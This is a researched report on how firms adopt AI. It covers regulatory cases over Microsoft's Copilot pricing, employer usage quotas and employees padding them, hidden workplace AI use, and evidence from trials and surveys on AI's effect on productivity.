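Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, took Microsoft to court in October 2025 over the way it introduced its AI assistant, Copilot. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the regulator alleges that the company told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. A "Classic" plan without Copilot was available at the old price, but subscribers saw it only after they had started to cancel. If all of them had paid the increase for a year, it would have cost them between A$108 million and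 A$135 million, depending on how many had each plan.

Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who moved back to the Classic plan by the end of that year. According to Maddocks (2025), an Australian law firm, the offer was not a settlement, and the ACCC is still seeking penalties.

By July 2026 Microsoft had filed its defence, but the court had not yet ruled. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) reports that Microsoft accepts that its emails did not mention the Classic plan. Microsoft argues that software subscribers expect new features, and that the Classic plan was a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave. Maddocks thinks the court will find this hard to accept, because a message that sets out a customer's choices can mislead by leaving out a cheaper one.

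The case concerns only home subscriptions, so it is not direct evidence about organisations. The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar consumer inquiry in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). A separate CMA investigation covers Microsoft's business software, which the regulator says has more than 15 million commercial users.

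In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business?* explains that this would let the regulator impose rules made for the company, but would not be a finding of wrongdoing. The CMA thinks that customers face barriers to switching, and plans to examine whether they can freely choose their AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) pointed out to the CMA that many Microsoft licences include Copilot Chat free of charge, though as a competitor it has an obvious interest in the outcome. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

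These cases show how a vendor can put AI in front of customers who did not ask for it. They don't measure how many of those customers used it or would have bought it anyway. The ACCC's belief that many subscribers would have chosen the Classic plan is a prediction.

### Forecasts and the people who hear them

Staff at AI developers expect much faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that 91% of the employees who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mainly about the future. Anthropic's employees see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but they also benefit if customers and investors share their optimism.

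Many people who use the tools are also optimistic. In the survey for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), more than 35% of respondents expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. People who answer an AI developer's survey are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most people, and few of them decide what a company buys.

Forecasts also tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. In 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, meaning it could do some of the work in them. The description of a research grant, *Employment Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the same estimate as a warning that 300 million jobs "face displacement". An executive who reads the second version will expect far larger savings than the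 original estimate implies.

Menkhoff's German experiment comes closest to testing whether publicity causes firms to adopt AI. Some firms in the experiment heard about studies that had found large productivity gains. The information led some firms to adopt AI, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of the productivity studies, and a summary of research is more sober than most publicity.

In the US working paper that compared expectations with outcomes, firms' forecasts of their own AI use were too high in late 2023 but about right two years later. But a firm can correctly predict that it will buy a tool and still be wrong about what it will gain from it.

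### When the enthusiasts are right

Bold claims about AI have often come true sooner than most experts expected, so enthusiasm about it is not proof of error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with a strong forecasting record when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median answers were 2030 for the experts and 2035 for the forecasters, but AI models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is a more recent example, from paid work.

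People remember bold forecasts that came true more easily than ones that failed, so a few successes don't make every vendor's promise credible. But managers who dismissed all such claims as hype would have been badly wrong about what the tools can now do. Pressure from an enthusiastic board may push a firm into a good decision that cautious managers would have put off.

Even a correct forecast can lead a firm to buy too early. Suppose a vendor says its tool will handle insurance claims reliably, and 18 months later it does. An insurer that let the tool decide claims from the first day would have exposed its customers to 18 months of avoidable errors. An insurer that spent those months running the tool alongside its staff, without acting on the tool's decisions, would have lost only the cost of the trial.

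## What happens when employers require AI use, or workers hide it?

Managers under pressure to adopt AI often pass that pressure on to their staff. Some set usage mandates, which require employees to use AI, often with a measured minimum. Meanwhile, many employees use AI without telling their employer. Mandates can make useful AI use look higher than it is, and hiding makes it look lower, so a firm where both happen may have little idea how much useful work employees do with AI.

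### Why employers count use instead of value

AI software automatically records how many requests each employee sends and how many tokens they use, but not whether the answers helped. To find that out, someone who knows the work would have to go through thousands of small tasks and compare each result with what the employee would have produced alone. Managers who want their staff to get value from AI therefore often set targets for usage instead.

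The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem in 1975, in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, one of his examples, hope for good teaching but reward published research. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom built a mathematical model of the problem, in which an employee divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A stronger reward for a measured task draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do best with a weak reward or a fixed wage, even though the employee would respond to a strong one.

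*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI mandates. Suppose an AI assistant is useful to a salesperson for 60 queries a month, and the employer requires 200. The salesperson can most easily make up the other 140 by repeating old questions or asking about the weather. If the employer lowers the target to 100, the salesperson drops 100 pointless queries and no useful ones. But the extra practice may also have taught the salesperson new uses, raising the number of useful queries to 90 a month. Lowering the target too early could cut that learning short. Gong and colleagues point out that a firm can find out what a high target was producing by lowering it and seeing what disappears.

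Tokens are a worse measure of AI use than queries, because employers pay for tokens. An employee who gets a good answer from one short request scores lower than one who runs an agent for an hour without making progress.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

Gong and colleagues studied the use of an AI assistant at a large Chinese maker of medical devices, to which they gave the pseudonym MedTech Corp. They had access to the full text and time of every query. The company introduced the assistant on 1 March 2025 for the roughly 5,000 of its 9,000 employees who work outside production, in sales, research, technical support and administration. It runs on LLMs from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with further training on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, but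 only 14.8% of employees had tried it by the end of the month.

On 31 March the chief executive's office required employees to make at least 200 queries a month to the assistant. Employees who fell short once would get a formal warning, and those who fell short repeatedly would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June.

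Even so, about 41% had never sent a query after three months. In the average branch, only about a third of employees came close to 200 queries in any month, so most apparently risked the penalty.

Those who did use the assistant paid close attention to the target. In a given month, 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. So many people would have had no reason to stop at the same number if they had been asking questions as their work required. They also sent more queries at the end of the month, when each of the last few days accounted for 7–8% of the month's total, compared with about 3% for each working day in the first half.

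The content of the queries supports the same conclusion. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of queries under the 200 target as low quality, meaning that they exactly repeated a query the employee had already sent that month, or were personal or unrelated to work. An LLM judged whether queries were related to work, and its judgements agreed well with those of three people on a sample of 1,000 queries.

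The true share of padding was probably higher than 31%, since an employee who made up a new question about a familiar product would have been counted as a genuine user. Some of the 31% may have been honest repeats by people hoping for a better answer, but repeats clustered near the deadline and became rarer when the target fell.

### What disappeared when the quota was halved

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the minimum to 100 without looking at what employees were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local personnel offices disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight more between August and December, and 15 still enforced the old minimum at the end of the year.

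Because of the confusion, Gong and colleagues had a comparison group. They measured how employees' behaviour changed in branches that had switched and subtracted the change over the same months in branches that still required 200. This removes the effects of permanent differences between employees and of anything that affected the whole company in a particular month.

| Outcome, per employee per month | Estimated effect of the lower target |
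|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (30% of the average) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| New, work-related queries | −2.7 (not significant) |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Although the target fell by 100, total use fell by only 29 queries because most employees had not been near 200. If a third of employees cut their use by 100 and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 33.

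Employees still aimed for the target, and 11% of active users now sent exactly 100 queries. But a quarter went more than 10% over the target, up from 5%, and the low-quality share of all queries fell from 31% to 18%. The end-of-month rush also eased.

Work-related queries fell by an estimated 2.7 a month. The fall was not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 12 a month to a gain of about 6, so a much larger loss is possible. The estimated loss also becomes larger and marginally significant in a version that allows each branch its own trend. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's work rose by 11.5 a month, from a starting level of roughly 12 to 15, so the less relevant work-related queries must have fallen by about 14. Some of what Gong and colleagues had counted as good use was therefore probably padding too.

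The sales result is the most striking and the least certain. It covers more than 500 salespeople but only eight branches, and its margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 13%. It holds up in several checks, including leaving out each branch in turn. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff had more time to sell, made better use of the assistant, or no longer had to fill their quota at the end of the month. Extra time alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the result. At two minutes each, 29 queries take about an hour a month, or 0.6% of working time, which is a small saving compared with a 7% increase in sales. That hour would matter more if it fell just when salespeople were trying to close deals.

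### What the study leaves open

The 200-query mandate began everywhere on the same day, so there are no branches without it for comparison, and we can't tell how many employees would have tried the assistant anyway. The jump of 31 percentage points in the first month makes it very likely that the mandate caused most of the increase, but Gong and colleagues present the jump as descriptive, not as a causal estimate.

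The causal evidence concerns the move from 200 to 100. It doesn't show whether 50 would have been better still, whether the company should have started at 100, or what would have happened if it had dropped the mandate. The branches that switched early also weren't chosen at random. They resembled the others beforehand and had followed similar trends, but a personnel office that quickly eases a burden on its staff might be better run in other ways that also help sales.

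Gong and colleagues also couldn't see whether employees used the answers they received. A sensible question about a product counts as good use even if the reply was wrong or nobody read it. MedTech's assistant was a chat tool from early 2025, and employees had to write each query themselves.

### Leaderboards, then spending caps

AI agents let employees run up usage without doing the typing themselves. In 2026, some large American technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens they consumed. Staff inflated their counts to climb the rankings, a practice the industry calls "tokenmaxxing".

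In May, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a ranking. The ranking, Kirorank, measured activity on Amazon's programming platform, Kiro. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that employees had created it themselves and that the rewards were internal badges. Staff gamed the ranking without the threat of a fine, although Amazon had also set a usage target of more than 80%.

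Amazon soon closed the ranking. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* quotes Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Treadwell said the ranking was well intended but had created extra costs. Amazon officially announced that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging adoption, while several employees believed the company dropped it because it was easy to game and wasteful (Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026)). Both explanations may be true, since a ranking can bring in new users for a while but later encourage mostly wasteful use.

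Uber had used up its budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by April, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that productivity was not rising in line with AI spending, according to a summary in Ground News' *Amazon Is the Latest Tech Giant to Face the Consequences*. By June, Uber, Meta, AT&T and Walmart were all limiting employees' AI use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes Meta's spending limits as a sharp reversal, because only months earlier its employees had been competing to use the most AI.

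These accounts come largely from unnamed insiders, and none gives the share of tokens that employees wasted. MedTech's 31% can't serve as an estimate, because the penalties and tools were different. But spending figures like Ramp's include wasted tokens as well as useful ones, so part of the use at the most intensive firms may have been padding.

A spending cap limits the cost of padding but relies on the same measure as a leaderboard, which is token use. Suppose two programmers each use $2,000 of tokens a month, one to climb a ranking and the other to finish a difficult project early. Someone has to look at their work to tell them apart. Capping each at $1,000 would save the same amount on both, but the employer would lose nothing of value from the first programmer and might lose far more than $1,000 from the second.

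Other employers still set quotas. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms (quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?*, 2026). "You can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value," Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford University, told the newspaper.

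### Did AI use count in Meta's layoffs?

A usage count matters more to employees if they can lose their jobs over it. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the employees selected for the cuts sued the company in a federal court in California on 13 July. All had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and they argue that Meta's selection methods disadvantaged people who had taken such leave.

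The lawsuit makes several separate claims, and Meta disputes each of them:

| Issue | What the employees allege | What Meta says |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Internal AI systems scored, ranked and selected people | Human managers made every decision |
| Whether AI use counted | Meta consulted dashboards of token use, and performance reviews partly reflected AI adoption | AI use was not a basis for layoffs or for performance reviews |
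| Effect of leave | Scores fell while people were away, and Meta did not correct for this | No plaintiff lost a job because of leave or disability |

The allegation about performance reviews comes from a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). It matters because Meta said in a sworn statement that managers' criteria for the layoffs included past performance ratings, along with job level, length of service, location and skills (Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Meta denies that the ratings reflected AI use. If they did, AI use could have influenced the layoffs even though people made all the decisions.

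*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) also quotes the complaint's argument that an employee on leave cannot accumulate such scores. This is a plausible flaw in a usage count. Someone who uses 10 million tokens in each month at work and takes six months of parental leave would end the year with 60 million, while a colleague with the same habits who took no leave would end with 120 million. Dividing by the months worked would remove the difference. The two sides disagree about whether Meta used such totals and whether it adjusted them.

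No ruling has established that AI use was a factor in the layoffs. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt them while the employees pursue their claims in private arbitration. He found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than a likelihood of success. But the employees had no evidence to rebut Meta's account because, in his words, "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you ...*). He therefore accepted Meta's account for that decision, without having tested it.

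At a hearing on 24 August, the judge said that the evidence so far did not suggest the employees were likely to win, and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). Arbitration is confidential, so the public may never learn what an audit finds. Employees elsewhere who suspect that their token count affects their job also have little way to check, and inflating the count may seem safe to them.

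### Why employees hide their use

Other employees downplay their AI use. Unapproved use means using tools the employer has not authorised or does not know about. It overlaps with hidden use, but some employees hide their use of permitted tools.

The largest survey on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with KPMG. It covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Nearly six in ten said they intentionally used AI at work. Of these, more than half had avoided revealing it or had presented AI-generated content as their own, and more than four in ten had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. The answers are self-reported, and a person who did something once counts the same as one who does it every day. The survey is also about two years old, and many employers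 have since bought tools and written policies.

Some workers hide their use of AI to protect their reputations. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports experiments in which people judged employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had other kinds of help. An employee who expects this reaction has good reason to hide AI use, even when the work is good.

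Employees may also hide their AI use because they worry about their jobs. Showing that AI can do half of a task may give the employer a reason to cut the job, and a third of the organisations in a survey cited by Stanford's AI Index expected AI-related staff reductions within a year. Another motive is to keep the time that AI saves. In the earlier example of a task that takes 60 minutes by hand and 26 with AI, an employee who tells a manager may be given more tasks to fill the 34 minutes saved.

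Some employees don't know whether they are breaking a rule. Fewer than half of respondents to the Melbourne survey said their employer had a policy on generative AI. If the rules are unclear, an employee who asks for permission may be refused, and carrying on quietly seems to risk very little.

Hidden use makes errors harder to catch. A manager who believes that a colleague wrote a report without AI will look for the colleague's usual mistakes and may not check whether the sources exist. Lijo's AI reviewers let through many more wrong figures when they believed that errors were rare, and a human reviewer who doesn't know that AI was used may make the same misjudgement. The firm also can't teach other staff what the employee has learned about using the tool well.

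### What leaves the firm, and what bans do

When employees use personal AI accounts, the firm may lose control of its data. Nearly half of the AI users in the Melbourne survey had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into public AI tools. The employer usually has no contract with the provider of a free account, so it can't limit how long the provider keeps the material or prohibit its use in training models. A firm that doesn't know about the account also can't ask the provider to delete the material.

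In 2023, Samsung found that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to ChatGPT, so it banned generative AI tools on company devices. Such a ban can stop a good deal of use, since most people don't want to risk their jobs and the employer can block websites on its own network. But the employer can't block them on an employee's own phone, and someone who photographs a document and sends it to a chatbot that way leaves no trace in the company's records.

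There is little direct evidence on how many employees get around workplace bans, but a national ban offers a rough comparison. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. A workplace ban may work better, because an employer has more power over its staff than a state has over internet users.

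Suppose a ban stops 40 of the 50 employees who paste company documents into free chatbots. Leaks fall by about four fifths if the other 10 are typical. If those 10 are the people with the most to gain from AI, leaks fall by less, and the employer is now less likely to notice them. The ban may still be worthwhile for a hospital or a defence company, where a single leak can do serious harm. At a firm whose staff mainly want help with routine letters, an approved tool with a proper contract would remove much of the reason to use a free chatbot.

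However, providing a tool does not ensure that staff will use it. MedTech gave its staff an assistant that could access company records, which public chatbots could not, but fewer than one in six tried it in the first month. Gong and colleagues did not observe whether the others were using another tool.

### When a mandate is worth it

The best argument for mandates is that people can't know how useful a tool is to them until they have tried it. Learning takes time and the benefit comes later, so busy employees can keep putting it off. MedTech's mandate overcame this for many people, and even under the 200 target, more than two thirds of queries were new and related to work. Without the mandate, the company might have concluded from the 14.8% figure that its staff had no use for the assistant.

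A quota can waste employees' time every month, even though they benefit from a first try only once. If all 5,000 employees sent 26 pointless queries a month, as the estimate for the higher target implies, they would send 130,000 in total. At one minute each, these would take more than 2,100 hours, the monthly working time of about 13 full-time employees. Employers therefore have a reason to make a mandate temporary, or at least to lower the target once people have had a chance to learn. MedTech had little to lose by lowering its target, because first use rose briefly after branches did so.

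A quota can also push people to use AI for tasks it does badly. Because a quota sets an amount of use regardless of the task, an employee who runs out of suitable tasks before the end of the month may use AI on unsuitable ones. Vague orders to use AI may also encourage workslop, which is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do or redo the substance. Such work does more harm than an off-task query about the weather.

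Karunakaran and co-authors found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to comply in name only. Employees are more likely to use AI if the employer presents it as a chance to develop their skills. Karunakaran therefore prefers persuasion to mandates, and suggests letting employees experiment and share what works. This advice fits the link that Bick and colleagues found between encouragement and use, though that link doesn't show whether encouragement leads to use or use leads to encouragement.

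Nobody has yet compared a mandate with encouragement in similar branches of the same firm. Until someone does, the MedTech evidence favours a low, temporary requirement to use a tool the firm has already tested, with someone reading a sample of the queries. Headquarters could have discovered the padding in April by checking the log, instead of waiting three months for complaints.

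## Does early adoption raise productivity?

MedTech's sales staff appear to have sold more after the company halved its AI quota, so heavier use of AI doesn't guarantee more output. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour of work or per employee. Experiments on single tasks, such as answering customers or writing, have often found that AI raises productivity considerably, yet most executives see no effect on their firm as a whole. Both findings can be right, because the time saved on one task can be spent on checking, waiting or less valuable work, leaving the firm as a whole no more productive.

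### METR's trials with programmers

In two trials, METR asked experienced programmers to list tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers recorded how long the work took. In the early 2025 trial, 16 programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, which still matters to anyone who measures productivity by asking people.

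A larger trial began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Trial and participants | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

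Both later intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. The trial's design also failed, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

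Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. A programmer might have one such task, which takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, and ten 2-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. Together they would take 40 hours by hand and 22 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submits only the ten small tasks, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of that increase. Reluctance to give up a tool doesn't prove that it raises productivity either, since people may like it because it makes work more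 pleasant.

One of METR's proposed remedies is to give everyone the same task. Its later pilot with Fable 5 did this but had no group working without AI, so it measured how much one model improved on another, not the total gain from using AI.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

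Speed and value can differ this much when people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, suppose an analyst's important work fills a 40-hour week. With AI, she finishes it in 30 hours and spends the other 10 making interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But if the charts are only as useful as 16 hours of her important work, her week is 1.4 times as valuable as before.

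METR suspects that even the estimates of value are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgement, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic.

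Self-reports disagree about whether the gains from AI are growing. METR's respondents thought the value they gained from AI had risen from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times a year later. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The two surveys reached different people and asked different questions. Developers may also have stopped noticing savings they now take for granted. Neither survey measures how much more staff produce with AI.

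### When code arrives faster than a team can check it

A programmer's change usually has to pass review and testing before users receive it. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and can review and test 25. If AI doubles the number written to 40, the team can release only 25, so its output rises by 25% instead of 100%. The other 15 join a queue, and after four weeks 60 changes are waiting, more than two weeks' work for the reviewers. The team can clear the queue by adding reviewers, automating more tests or checking less carefully, though the last sends more errors to users.

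DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, measures the throughput and instability of software delivery. Throughput is how many changes a team delivers and how quickly. Instability is how often a release needs an immediate fix or leads to unplanned repair work. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability.

A year later the result for throughput had reversed. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that greater AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. The report drew on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput had improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

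DORA found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm that instability does to products or to staff, who reported more burnout where releases were unstable. It was testing some developers' argument that failures matter less when a team can repair them quickly with AI.

The survey can't prove that AI caused either change. Respondents described their own teams, and DORA's measure of adoption combined how much they relied on AI, how readily they turned to it and how much they trusted it. People on teams that already work well may trust AI more, which would make AI look better than it is. The finding on instability is harder to explain this way, since failed releases should make people trust AI less. The survey is also dated in one respect, because 61% of respondents had never used AI as an agent working in the background.

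Software records show a similar bottleneck in code review. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that AI assistants helped developers complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review. These figures imply about 64% more pull requests per task, so reviewers' work would have grown much faster than the number of completed tasks. The organisations' overall delivery did not improve, so an employer that measured output by pull requests would have greatly overestimated the gain.

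Teams appear to be fixing the quality problem before the delay, according to more recent data. In October 2026, CircleCI, which sells automated testing, analysed more than 22 million test runs from August. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that test success on the shared version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and that developers were repairing breakages sooner. But most teams were not delivering faster. Test runs on separate, unfinished versions had risen by 40% since the first quarter, so developers were starting more work than their teams could finish. CircleCI has an interest in selling more testing, but its records don't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed.

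Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). To catch up with this output, the company reviewed its quality controls and changed its software testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo faulty releases.

Without such work, failures can rise faster than output. A company that releases 1,000 changes a month and has to fix 5% of them has 50 failures. If it doubles its releases and the failure rate rises to 6%, it has 120. DORA's sample calculator assumes the same rise in the failure rate and puts the extra cost of downtime at $344,000 (reported in InfoQ, 2026). This figure is an illustration, not a measurement from a real company, and it does not include time lost to colleagues' poor AI output.

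### What executives see

A real time saving in one department may be too small to notice across a firm. If programmers make up a tenth of the staff and spend a third of their time writing code, cutting that coding time by 18% frees 0.6% of the firm's working time. The freed time raises measured productivity only if people use it to produce something the firm can sell, or if the firm manages with fewer staff.

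Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about the effects of AI. In the revised results from March 2026, 69% of firms used AI. But 89% reported that it had no effect on productivity, defined as the volume of sales per employee, over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

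The 89% is a share of all firms, including those that don't use AI. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, roughly 16% of users reported one. The three-year period also began around the time of ChatGPT's release, when few firms had anything to measure.

Yotzov and colleagues put the average productivity gain so far at 0.29%, but this figure depends on how they converted executives' answers into numbers. They counted any effect below 5% as 2.5% and any effect above 5% as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% therefore had to choose between "no impact" and an answer that counted as 2.5%, five times the true gain.

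The same executives expected much more from the next three years:

| Who answered | Expected change in productivity | Expected change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

The figures for employees come from a separate survey of about 3,000 people, summarised in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). Yotzov and colleagues have some reason to trust the executives, who have accurately forecast their firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But executives have very little experience of forecasting what AI will do over three years.

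Executives also find it hard to judge the gains they already have. In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 senior finance executives at US firms how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and used those answers to calculate a second estimate of the productivity gain. For example, if a firm credited AI with 0.5% more revenue and 0.1% fewer staff, its implied gain would be about 0.6%.

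That is also roughly the average implied gain for 2025, and the executives expected about 1.8% for 2026. Their direct estimates were consistently higher than the implied ones. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap to sales that have yet to arrive and quality improvements that revenue doesn't yet reflect. Wishful thinking would produce the same gap, and METR's programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

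### The European estimate of 4%

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study by researchers at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, reached a more favourable result without relying on self-reported effects of AI. It used data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States, and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average in the short run. Employment didn't fall, and wages were higher at firms that adopted AI.

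Firms that are already productive are more likely to adopt AI, so simply comparing firms with and without it can't show whether adoption raises productivity. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* describes how researchers addressed this by matching each European firm with similar American firms by sector, size, investment and other characteristics. They used the American firms' adoption rate, which the European firm's own success can't have influenced, to indicate how well AI suited that kind of firm.

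The calculation, which economists call an instrumental-variable estimate, divides a difference in productivity by a difference in AI use. In a hypothetical example, AI use is 10 percentage points higher in one group of American firms than in another. The European firms that resemble the first group are 5 percentage points more likely to use AI than those that resemble the second, and 0.2% more productive on average. If AI use explains the whole difference in productivity, then 5 extra adopters in every 100 firms raised the average by 0.2%, which is a gain of 4% per adopter.

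This approach is reliable only if nothing else connects American adoption with European productivity. That assumption would fail if, for example, cheaper cloud computing had made the same kinds of firms on both sides of the Atlantic more productive and more likely to adopt AI. Matching firms on their characteristics reduces this risk but can't remove it.

The study attributes the 4% rise in output per worker to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment, software or other capital. Firms have to pay for that capital, so the rise is not a 4% return. Baslandze and colleagues found that capital deepening accounted for only about 15% of the near-term gains at American firms, most of which rent their AI through subscriptions. They linked the gains mainly to better products and to reaching more customers. The two studies used different methods and firms, but their disagreement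 leaves it unclear how AI raises productivity, even if it does.

The European estimate is also far above what executives report. If every firm using AI in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had gained 4%, the average gain across all firms would be about 2.8%, nearly ten times the 0.29% they found. Executives may have missed some of the gain, since sales per employee change for many reasons. The European estimate may also include the effects of other investments. It is good evidence that some firms have benefited, particularly medium-sized and large ones, where the estimated gains were largest, but weaker evidence that a typical firm should expect 4%.

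### Did 95% of organisations get no return?

A much gloomier claim, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, has circulated since it appeared in *The GenAI Divide*, an August 2025 report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project drew on 52 interviews with organisations, 153 questionnaires from senior leaders at conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

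The figure comes from the 5% of organisations that had successfully introduced an AI tool built for a specific task. A tool counted as a success if its users or executives judged that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% included organisations that had never tried such a tool. Only 20% of all organisations had reached the pilot stage, and about one in four of those succeeded. For general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, the report put the share of successful introductions at about 40%.

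The 95% could include organisations that gained a little from a specialised tool, or a lot from ordinary chat assistants, so "no return" is the wrong description of them. The sample was also small and not random. If the 5% came from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) cites the NANDA project's observation that tools companies build for themselves often fail, and that employees then turn to unapproved ones. When this happens, the official project shows no return even though some staff are working faster.

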